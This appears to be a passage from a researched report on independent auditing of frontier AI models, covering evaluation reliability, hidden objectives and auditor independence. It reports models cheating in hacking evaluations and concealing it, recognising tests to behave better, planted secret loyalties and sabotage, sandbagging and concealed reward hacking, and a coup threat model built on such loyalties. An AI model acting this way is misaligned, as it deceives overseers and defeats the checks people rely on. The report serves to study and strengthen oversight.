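**Deliberate attackers** are a deeper problem because they don't choose their requests at random. Suppose one phrasing in 10 million gets past the safeguards. Three million random trials would probably miss it, but an attacker who searches cleverly might find it in an afternoon, use it repeatedly and post it online. The 3/*n* rule therefore suits accidents better, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files. For attacks, the time and money experts spent trying to break the safeguards are more informative than the number of refusals.

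### Models that cheat

So far the failures have mostly made models look safer or weaker than they are. Cheating can make them look more capable. In July 2026 AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined how often models broke the rules in its hacking tests, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the testing software. None had instructions to cheat, and all of them tried. The Decoder gives the rates, based on 475 runs per model:

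| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Another AI model counted the cases and may have missed some. Asking the models themselves was not a reliable alternative, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. AISI therefore has people review the transcripts before it publishes a capability result. Reviewers can also find results that understate what a model can do, since AISI notes that bugs sometimes stop an agent from solving a task it could otherwise manage.

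How a tester scores cheating can decide the result. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at a 50% success rate in three ways. It was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those runs, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. The 95% interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these estimates robust, but it still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. The conclusion seems reasonable, but it should have a lower assurance level because it rests partly on the company's own evidence.

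### Models that recognise a test

If a model can detect that it is being tested, it may behave better than it does with customers, which would make the test a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. It used 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model several questions about where a transcript came from. It scored the answers by AUROC, which is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Within each family of closed models, the newest did best.

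These figures show what models can recognise when asked, and they may notice less when nobody asks. Li and colleagues also had to use public conversations, which may differ from a company's real traffic. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found further evidence in the internal activity of six models. A simple classifier trained on that activity could separate test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model.

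Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise who is asking or that they are being tested. In August 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who seemed to be asking. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that the effects were small on average, but that models tended to answer employees of AI labs more cautiously. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to have recognised the evaluation.

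A model's ability to recognise tests probably distorts results most in tests of how it behaves when left to itself. A separate filter that blocks biology requests works the same way whether or not the model recognises the test. For tests of behaviour, Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognisable the test was alongside the result. An auditor with white-box access can also try to counteract recognition by adjusting the model's internal activity. In a 2025 study also described in *A Calibrated Instrument*, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then used this method to make it behave during a test as it did with real users. This is encouraging, but they had trained the model themselves and knew what to look for.

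### Having someone repeat the result

Repeating a test can show whether the result depends on one team's tools. In January METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks and different testing software. The estimates changed but generally stayed within the original margins of error. METR had estimates for 33 models and couldn't redo them all, partly because some were no longer publicly available. An audit contract should therefore require the company to keep every version that an auditor has tested.

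It is even better if the second team designs its own test. After OpenAI published its 0% result for GPT-6 Astra, AISI ran simulations to see whether the model would make unauthorized attacks on software supply chains, the shared code that other programs rely on. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra did so more often than previous OpenAI models. Both results may be correct, because the tests were different. But a customer who had read only OpenAI's announcement would have been too confident that the model stays within its limits.

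### What current models can do, and whether tests keep up

Most of the dangerous abilities that AISI reported on in 2026 involve hacking, and models have improved at it very quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated network. AISI then built harder ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December both models had broken into the hardest network in every completed run, without human help and even though the designers had not planted a way in.

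Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest taking 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. By the same reasoning as the 3/*n* rule, 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. The conditions also favoured the model, because AISI had turned off its safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave it a head start. A real company might well have noticed the attack. However, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile systems, including some that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. Because those flaws were in real software, that result can't be attributed to the simulation's favourable conditions.

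Safeguards on closed models may delay misuse for only a limited time. AISI found that two recent models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking abilities of closed models from four to seven months earlier. Anyone can fine-tune such a model to remove its refusals. AISI cautions that open models may take longer to match the latest jumps in ability. In October, AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open protein models was an effective safeguard, but that further training might undo it.

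The tests are becoming too easy for the newest models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June, never solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, but GPT-6 Astra, from September and one generation later, solved it every time. Zero Energy therefore can't be used to tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra is any better than GPT-6 Astra. METR has a similar problem, because its tasks are too short to measure a time horizon of 270 hours.

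Testers don't have enough people to design new tasks and check the transcripts. This is a bigger obstacle for this kind of test than the cost of computing, which is $50 a run. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that because capacity is limited, some models are measured late or not at all. AISI worries that faster releases will leave outside evaluators too little time to check for cheating.

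The shortage matters most for reassuring results. If a model breaks into a computer system once, that proves it can, even if the test was hurried. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but it's also possible that the test budget was too small, the software had a bug or the model performed below its ability. Ruling out these other explanations takes time. As models improve, developers will also find it harder to argue that theirs lack a dangerous ability, and will depend more on safeguards. A test that finds no way around a safeguard proves less than a test that finds no dangerous ability.

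Some of this work can be done faster. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps running a test where the results are uncertain and stops where they are stable. AISI is also trying to predict the results of expensive tests from cheaper runs. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions change. An auditor could then run a small set of secret tests on every new version of the biology model, and repeat the full campaign when the scores change or the company changes a safeguard.

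## Looking for hidden objectives and tampering

The biology model could pass every test described so far and still serve someone other than its users. A hidden objective is a goal or loyalty that a model has but doesn't show in normal use. Researchers call a hidden loyalty to a particular person, company or state a secret loyalty, and whoever benefits from it the principal. A model may develop a hidden objective by accident during training, or someone may add one by tampering with the model or its data.

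### Why governments need this check

Suppose a ministry asks a model to compare three cloud suppliers, and the model slightly favours its own maker. Any single answer would look like a reasonable opinion, but if thousands of officials relied on the model, its maker could win contracts it didn't deserve without anyone noticing. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report that 64% of US federal employees use AI daily or several times a week. In their more alarming military examples, intelligence analysts might rely on a model that underestimates an enemy, or a drone might work perfectly in tests and then fail to attack targets with a certain marking.

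*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) points to Grok 4, a commercial model that in July 2025 looked up Elon Musk's views before answering some political questions. Musk heads xAI, the company that made the model. xAI said the behaviour was unintended. Whether or not that is true, a minister using the model would have got answers shaped by Musk's opinions.

A government has good reason to look for a model that favours a foreign state or a supplier, but little reason to look for one that favours its own leaders. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* argues that this is a serious gap in the United States, where all the government bodies able to test frontier models belong to the executive branch. That branch also buys the models, licenses chip exports and enforces competition law, so a company might favour the administration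 without being asked. The foundation wants Congress to set up its own evaluator, perhaps within the Government Accountability Office. Company executives have the same conflict of interest when their own staff run the audit.

### How a secret loyalty could help someone seize power

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove one of the main obstacles to a coup, the need for many people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and civil servants can refuse orders or alert the public. In mature democracies, soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect others to do the same, so few people attempt a coup. If AI systems replaced many of these people, whoever controlled the systems would need far fewer supporters.

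An openly loyal system would attract scrutiny, but a secretly loyal one could behave properly through testing and years of service until its principal ordered it to act. It wouldn't need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions. Forethought also worries that systems inside an AI company could pass a loyalty on to the systems they help to build, including military ones. The original tampering might be several generations old by the time an army tested the system it was buying. Auditors should therefore start with the models that a company uses to build other models.

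The argument depends on AI becoming much more capable than it was in April 2025, and on armies and ministries relying on it heavily. Detection may also improve as quickly as deception does. Perhaps the best objection is that a government can buy from several companies, so no single company's models control enough force to seize power. Forethought recommends this for military systems, but warns that rising costs could leave very few companies at the frontier. A determined leader could also cancel the audits. The reply is that many people would seize power only if it were easy, so an imperfect check could still stop them.

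Researchers disagree about who is most likely to tamper with a model. Banerjee and Aarne think foreign states are, because they have the resources and a record of sabotage. Forethought is more worried about the leaders of AI companies. An auditor has to plan for both, and a chief executive can often override the security that a foreign spy would have to get past.

### Comparing possible beneficiaries

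An auditor can look for a hidden loyalty in a model by asking it the same question about different people. For example, the auditor describes a corruption scandal, asks whether the minister should resign, and then repeats the question with only the minister's name changed. The other names serve as matched controls, which are needed because ordinary models also have political leanings and sometimes go along with an extreme user.

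In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (May 2026), Lamerton and Roger showed that an auditor may learn little without knowing whom a model might secretly favour. They built models of three sizes that encouraged users to commit extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only in certain circumstances. They questioned each model in five ways, collecting 30 answers each time. The detection rate was zero when the auditor knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, and still zero when the auditor also knew the circumstances that triggered it. (By the 3/*n* rule, a zero from 30 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.) When the auditor knew the politician's name but not the circumstances, the rate was between 0% and 17%, depending on the model and the method.

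Auditors who knew both the principal's name and the circumstances could detect loyalty more easily, but they also got false alarms. An automated auditor called Petri held 20 conversations with each model, and people checked the results. The three loyal models behaved loyally in 40% to 50% of the conversations, but the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of them before anyone had tampered with it. Changing the names helped in a separate test, where the mid-sized model behaved loyally 18% of the time for its real principal and 4% to 8% for four other politicians.

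An auditor needs about 115 conversations per name to tell a rate of 18% from one of 6%, accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real difference. The auditor also has to guess the right circumstances. With 200 possible principals and 50 situations, there are 10,000 combinations, so even 20 conversations for each would require 200,000 in total. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a model with no hidden objective would produce about 500 alarms. The auditor can therefore treat alarms from the first round only as leads, and has to retest them with new conversations. Lamerton and Roger suggest starting with the most likely principals. For a ministry's model, these might include its maker, the head of government and a few foreign states.

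The test situations also have to be realistic. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes three models trained to sabotage work at Anthropic. On most tasks unrelated to Anthropic, they behaved much like models without that training. An auditor of a ministry's model would therefore need real ministry tasks and documents, which would also make it harder for the model to recognise a test.

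### Examining the model's internals

Examining a model's internals ought to help, because a loyalty hidden in conversation may still leave traces in the model's internal activity, but the evidence so far is mixed.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. An AI investigator questioned a model, made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. The investigator did this 16 times per model with each set of tools. Using ordinary chat, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool had a second AI model write many varied passages for the investigated model to continue, and raised the success rate to 58% without using the model's internals.

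Tools for reading or adjusting a model's internals helped with only some of the models. In the group where they helped most, they raised the success rate from about 40% to 47%. With the models that best resisted questioning, they made the results slightly worse. One tool adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more honest. This cut the overall success rate to 22%, partly because it produced confessions to faults the models didn't have and the investigator followed false leads.

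These results may reflect the investigator's limits more than the tools'. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a small model from 2025 and often failed to follow up good evidence. For example, one of the 56 models cheated on programming tests. A tool pointed to programming competitions, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and coding.

Human auditors have also had trouble using models' internal activity. In the sandbagging game run by Taylor and colleagues, simple classifiers trained on this activity correctly flagged deception in one model, but they also flagged harmless quirks in honest models, and the auditors struggled to tell which flags to trust.

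### Searching the training data and the change records

Anthropic's 2025 auditing game suggests that training data is very useful to an auditor. The company trained a model to exploit flaws in how its work was graded and to keep this goal secret, and four teams tried to discover the goal. Three succeeded, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that the successful teams had the weights and the training data, while the team that failed could only query the model. Only one team failed, though, and it may have been unlucky.

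*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI agent did in the same game. It won 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early idea. Running many agents and pooling their findings raised the win rate to 42%. Being able to search the training data and examine the model's internals was key to winning. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so it may do worse elsewhere.

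Lamerton and Roger tried a simpler data check, in which an AI model rated 100 random training conversations for how worrying they were. When 12.5% of the data was tainted, five of the seven conversations with the worst rating were tainted. When 3.125% was tainted, one of the three with the worst rating was. A single real find is enough to start an investigation, but in both trials the model also gave its worst rating to two clean conversations, about 2% of the clean ones. At that rate, a set of 10 million conversations would produce about 200,000 false alarms. Banerjee and Aarne also know of no way to detect some kinds of disguised tampering in data, so a search that finds nothing can't show that the data is clean.

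Auditors can also look for tampering by checking records of who changed what. Forethought wants them to see the training code, the code that generated the training data and the detailed history of changes. Banerjee and Aarne would also record where each piece of data came from, every filter or edit applied to it, and which model wrote any AI-generated text. They suggest testing the filters by adding samples known to be harmful and checking whether the filters catch them.

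Suppose the March version of the ministry's model favours one supplier, but the February version didn't. The auditor can list every change to the data and code between the two versions, find out who made and approved each one, and ask why. A change that an executive pushed through without the usual second approval deserves a particularly close look. The company should keep these records where no executive can edit them.

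Someone could also replace the approved weights with altered ones. To detect this, the company computes a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if any part of the file does. Forethought suggests doing this immediately after training, storing the fingerprint in several safe places and regularly checking the weights against it. A match shows that the weights haven't changed since the fingerprint was made, but someone may have tampered with the model earlier, during training.

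### What changed with more access

| Experiment | What the auditors had | Hidden objectives found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 game | Queries only | None, by one team | Not measured |
| The same game | Weights and training data | Found by all three teams | Not measured |
| The same game, Bricken and colleagues | AI agent with chat, internals and data search | 13% of runs, or 42% with pooled findings | Not measured |
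| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | Transcripts, prompts and internals | One of two | All three clean models |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Automated conversations and a human reader | Three of three | Neither of two clean models |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agent with chat, then with the best extra tool | 35.5% of runs, then 58% | Not measured |
| Lamerton and Roger | Questions, principal unknown | 0% of answers | None |
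| Lamerton and Roger | Questions, principal known | 0% to 17% of answers | None |
| Lamerton and Roger | Petri, principal and circumstances known | 40% to 50% of conversations | Up to 70% of conversations with a clean model |

The experiments marked "not measured" included no clean models, so they can't show how often the auditors would have accused one.

Access to training data seems to have made the most difference. That may be why examining internals looked useful in Anthropic's game but disappointing in the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, whose investigator had no training data to search. Their best tool also needed special access, because ordinary customers usually can't give a model raw text outside the chat format. In the sandbagging game, being allowed to train the models helped the auditors find the sandbagger they had missed, though most of their verdicts were still wrong.

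Having a person read the evidence also made a large difference. In the test by Treutlein and colleagues, the automated auditor alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but lost it when it averaged and summarised about 2,100 conversations. A researcher who read the most suspicious conversations classified all five models correctly within two hours. However, nobody had trained these saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the result doesn't show that the same audit would catch a model that hid its sabotage.

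### Keeping sealed copies

Auditors in 2029 may have tools that can find what auditors missed in 2026, but they can use them on a 2026 model only if somebody has kept it. A company could encrypt a copy of each important version, give its fingerprint to outsiders, and divide the key so that no one person can open the copy. Later auditors could then examine the exact version that a ministry used, or compare versions to see when a hidden loyalty first appeared. They could also check old models that helped build current ones. Sealed copies might also deter tampering, because an executive who can fool today's auditors can't be sure of fooling auditors ten years from now.

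One copy of the weights of a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, would take up 2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Saving the weights at each of 100,000 training steps would take 200,000 terabytes, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that storing such detailed records would be a major bottleneck. A sensible compromise would be to seal a copy after each main stage of training and at each release, together with the change records and the software needed to run the model.

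In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its released models for at least as long as the company exists. *Proof of retention* notes that outsiders can't check such a promise. It proposes that companies regularly publish a short mathematical proof that they still hold a file matching the registered fingerprint, without revealing anything about the file's contents. But Anthropic's promise covers released models, and the coup argument applies at least as much to models that a company uses internally. Sealed copies also can't undo harm done before auditors discover a hidden loyalty.

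### What a clean result means

Suppose that one model in 100 has a secret loyalty, and that an audit catches half of these models but wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones. A clean result lowers the chance that a model is secretly loyal from 1% to about 0.6%. A flag raises it only to about 5%, so the auditor should look for other evidence, such as tainted data or an unexplained change, before accusing anyone. If the audit caught only 10% of secretly loyal models, it would flag them at the same rate as clean ones, and its result would not change the 1% estimate.

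Auditors can estimate these rates by practising on both clean models and models with planted objectives. An honest report might read: "We looked for loyalty to these 40 people and organisations, in these situations and with this access. In a practice run, we found six of ten planted loyalties and wrongly flagged one of ten clean models." Even those figures might be too optimistic, because Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge by themselves.

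The Foundation for American Innovation hopes that regular audits would let a company truthfully tell a government official that it can't plant a hidden loyalty in a model without being caught. No company could truthfully say that with current methods. A clean result might justify letting a ministry use a model to summarise documents that staff can check, but not putting one model in sole charge of weapons or of monitoring other models. Banerjee and Aarne recommend monitoring models while they are in use, and suggest buying from several developers so that officials can use one model to check another's work.

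## Choosing auditors and keeping them independent

An audit of the biology model needs biologists who know the hard steps in making a weapon, security testers, and people who can train a frontier model and search its training data. These auditors also need to be able to report that the model is dangerous without losing their next contract. No single organisation has all of these people, and many of the best-qualified people depend on the developers for access, work or money.

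### The candidates

| Candidate | Skills | Access to secrets | Speed | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Strong on testing models; can ask intelligence agencies about threats | Staff with security clearances; sometimes legal powers | Slow to hire | No fee to lose, but ministers may want good news |
| Private firms | Strong on governance and security; few experts on frontier models | Whatever the contract allows | Quick to add staff | The client can go elsewhere |
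| Non-profit evaluators | Often know most about how models misbehave | Whatever the developer agrees to | Quick to start, but small | Fear of losing access; friendships with developers' staff |
| Mixed teams | Members fill one another's gaps | Only cleared members see the most sensitive material | Slow to set up | Members can check one another, but may each blame the others for a mistake |

Britain's AISI is among the best-funded government testers, with more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in 2025. The American centre, CAISI, is much smaller, and in 2024 Congress set aside at most $10 million for its predecessor. Public bodies can also have accidents. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after its agents acted against real people during a hacking test. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute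 resumed most of its work by 1 October, after tightening internet controls and adding live monitoring. A country with only one public tester has no other public body to take over during such a pause.

The non-profit METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Experienced evaluators are harder to find than money. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's autumn assessment of one question at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people just over eleven weeks, or about half a year's work for one person.

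Non-profits that hold several developers' secrets are also attractive targets for thieves. In March 2026 attackers stole a key from METR and used up its credits for public models. In May others tried to reach internal data through an access point METR had accidentally left exposed. METR (2026) believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

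Private firms could grow fastest. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead it. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that a proposed US law, the FRONTIER Act, would draw engineers and insurers into independent checking by creating a market for it. That could relieve the shortage of assessors that the Frontier Model Forum (2025) described, but a market where developers are the customers will reward the firms they like.

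### Matching the auditor to the risk

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine audit regimes to see when governments do the audits themselves. The regimes cover aircraft, medical software, company accounts, financial products, radio devices, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. Public bodies take part in every stage of an aviation audit. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body mainly checks the auditors.

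The researchers turned this pattern into three steps. For the risk that the biology model helps someone make a weapon, they would go roughly as follows:

1. **How critical is the audit?** This depends on how badly outsiders could be hurt, how uncertain the risk is, how much it costs to check the developer's claims, and how sensitive the information is. An engineered disease could kill people who never used the model. Experts disagree about how much help a model gives, the tests need specialists and deep access, and the results could guide an attacker. The audit is therefore highly critical, which calls for a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints.
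2. **Who can do it efficiently?** A regulator could never test every radio on the market, but only a few companies build frontier models. A slower public body can probably cope with that number if it can hire or borrow enough biologists.
3. **Which auditor fits?** A government institute could lead, with outside biologists whom it appoints and clears. The company's engineers would help to collect evidence, but they shouldn't judge it.

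A private firm could instead audit the same company's release records. Checking whether managers approved a release before the test results arrived is familiar work and reveals little that would help an attacker. Stein and colleagues would leave most governance and security audits to private firms, with a public body setting standards and checking the firms' work.

The nine cases show who does the auditing, but they don't measure whether the audits work. Stein and colleagues also rated each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on several factors. Accounting averaged 1.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. Advanced AI's average ranged from 1.7 to 2.86, so it could belong near accounting or above nuclear cybersecurity. Whether readers favor government auditors or private firms will therefore depend on how dangerous they already think AI is. The steps are more useful for dividing up the parts of one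 audit than for settling that disagreement.

Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction could need hundreds of public auditors, with up to a dozen collecting evidence on a single threat. A dozen people on each of four threats at six companies would come to 288. They also scaled other regulators' staff numbers to the size of the American AI industry in 2024. The results ranged from under 30 to 2,000, which is too wide to base a budget on.

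### When the company picks and pays

A company that chooses its own auditor can respond to a harsh report by hiring someone else the following year. The auditor knows this, and may soften a doubtful finding without being asked.

The choice of auditor can bias the result even if every auditor is honest. Suppose the biology model's safeguards are borderline, and each of five honest auditors has an even chance of judging them adequate. A company that sounds out all five before hiring one has about a 97% chance of finding at least one who will approve. The White House accord, which doesn't define an auditor, leaves companies free to shop around like this.

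### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on this conflict comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants that could pollute heavily needed a yearly environmental audit, and they chose and paid the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system, and the rest had a new one:

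- The trial assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, which was high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent technicians went back and repeated a random 20% of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the technicians' checks put the true figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were also more honest at the plants that didn't choose or pay them. This suggests that the false reports came more from bad incentives than from bad firms.

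The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. This is a modest fall, but most of it came from the worst polluters. Because the regulator could punish plants severely, accurate reports gave them a reason to clean up.

The trial tested the changes mostly as a package, so it can't show how much each one mattered. It does show that a financial conflict of interest can ruin an audit even when the measurement is simple, and there is little reason to expect AI auditors to be more resistant. Other parts of the trial apply less well to AI. A second technician can re-measure the particles in smoke, and a second team can rerun the biology model's test questions, but that team can't measure whether the company's threat model is good enough. Gujarat also had enough auditors for random assignment to make a difference. It would change much less with three qualified organisations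 and six developers. And an honest report may not improve a developer's conduct if, as under the accord, nobody can penalise the developer for the findings.

### Arthur Andersen and the US audit overseer

Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, audited the energy company Enron until Enron collapsed in December 2001. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Andersen's staff had permanent offices in Enron's headquarters. When Carl Bass, an Andersen partner, objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account.

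The $52 million was only about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole could easily have afforded to lose Enron. The Houston office depended on Enron much more. A rule that forbids auditors to be "financially dependent" on a client should therefore apply not only to the whole firm but also to the office, and to the partner whose bonus depends on keeping the client.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It can fine firms or bar them from auditing listed companies. The act also stops auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and requires the lead partner on an audit to be replaced after five years. If a member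 of the audit team takes a top finance job at the client, the firm can't audit that client for a year.

Companies still choose and pay their auditors, although a committee of independent directors now makes the choice instead of the managers. The results are mixed. In 2023 the PCAOB found that in 46% of the audits it inspected, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The PCAOB deliberately picks many risky audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. Inspection seems to help. Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, including auditors in countries that kept the PCAOB's inspectors out. Auditors open to inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls and more doubts about whether clients would survive.

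AI auditors would be easier to inspect than accounting auditors in one respect, because they can save every prompt and transcript for inspectors to reread. But accounting inspectors have detailed rules to check against, and a bankruptcy eventually exposes a bad audit. If an AI auditor misses a hidden loyalty, the mistake may go unnoticed for years. Inspectors also need safeguards against leaks. In 2019 KPMG, another large accounting firm, paid a $50 million penalty after some of its staff used leaked lists of upcoming PCAOB inspections to improve their paperwork.

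### Remedies

| Remedy | How it could work for AI | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Central payment | Developers pay a levy into a fund, which pays the auditors | Developers may lobby the fund's managers |
| Random assignment | A public body draws from the qualified auditors that have no conflicts | A small pool leaves little to draw from |
| Cooling-off periods | Auditors can't join the developer for a year or two, and its former staff can't audit it | It shrinks a pool of experts who often change employers |
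| Disclosure | Auditors publish fees, free computing, shares, personal ties and who could edit the report | Readers can't tell how far a tie affected the findings |
| Accreditation | Auditors must find planted faults in test models before they can work | Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones |
| Inspection of auditors | Inspectors rerun some tests and reread the transcripts | It takes the same scarce experts as auditing |

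Paying auditors from a central fund would cost little. If a year of deep auditing cost $5 million per company, six companies would owe the fund $30 million in total, less than half of what METR raised in six months. Inspecting auditors' work is also worth starting early, because it can catch carelessness or bias while companies still choose their own auditors. Random assignment should probably wait until there are more auditors.

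Frequent reassignment also has a drawback, since a new team needs months to learn how a developer works. GovAI wants embedded assessments to be continuous, which makes evaluators better informed but also gives them time to become friends with the people they assess. A non-renewable term of perhaps three years would keep most of the knowledge and remove the reward for pleasing the company.

As another protection, the AI Evaluator Forum suggests in its open letter that developers host several evaluation organisations and let them explain publicly where they disagree. A company that wanted a lenient verdict would then have to find several lenient organisations.

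### Licensing auditors

California's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and give people a way to report an auditor's misconduct. A public list would help a hospital or a regulator identify an auditor, but this is a light form of oversight because enrolment doesn't test whether the auditor can detect a model that deliberately underperforms in evaluations.

California's SB 813 was much more ambitious when Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025. The attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI systems, and could have withdrawn the designation from any that did the job badly. A developer with a certificate would have had a legal defence if sued over harm from the system. Virginia's HB 797 takes up the same idea of state-approved private organisations that check AI systems.

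The legal defence would give developers a strong reason to volunteer, but it would also make an easy certificate more valuable. Gujarat's plants bought false reports to avoid a regulator, and a developer facing a billion-dollar lawsuit would have far more to gain from one. If developers can choose among several certifying bodies, the state has to inspect those bodies closely, or they may compete by being lenient. A safer version would give the defence only to developers that had no say in who certified them.

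Accountants are already entering the market without new laws. AIUC, a start-up that insures AI agents, wrote a standard for them called AIUC-1. Schellman, an accounting firm that specialises in security and privacy checks, became the first approved auditor under it. AIUC has a good reason to want strict audits, because it loses money when a certified agent causes damage. But the standard is for businesses that sell or use AI agents. Nobody could write a policy large enough to cover an engineered pandemic, and an insurer has no financial reason to care how large the damage is beyond the policy's limit.

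### A standing board or fixed standards

Accreditation and inspection both need standards to measure auditors against, and someone has to keep those standards current. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that fixed standards for AI audits could do harm. AI changes quickly, so standards soon go out of date, but a company that passes an obsolete test can still advertise that it passed. Several organisations also write their own standards, which lets companies follow the easiest or ignore them all. The paper calls for a permanent board to update the standards and auditing methods, as similar bodies do in accounting, aviation and nuclear power. The standards would cover how a company develops its systems as well as the finished product.

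GPT-6 Astra recently got full marks on ExploitBench, a hacking test. A law that named this test would still require it after it had stopped distinguishing between the best models, while a board could replace it at its next meeting.

Cotra's doubts about the science apply to a board too. She points out that when a model scores well on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether it is safe or was just trained to do well on them. A board of experts can't settle that by voting, and its approval might make a weak test look authoritative. Developers will also have the most money, and the most technical staff to send to its meetings. These are good reasons to limit the board's power and publish its disagreements, but they are even stronger objections to fixed standards, which are harder to correct.

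A board that changes its rules often can also be unfair to the companies it covers. The simplest solution is to set the criteria at the start of each audit and apply any changes to the next one. If the board discovers halfway through an audit that a test is useless, the auditor can finish the audit but should report the problem.

### Anthropic's terms for its evaluators

Until laws or boards exist, each developer writes its own terms, and Anthropic's are among the most detailed. In October 2026 Anthropic listed what an evaluator needs, including expertise and independence. It defines independence as holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. The announcement sets out three levels of access, which 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, describes in Japanese:

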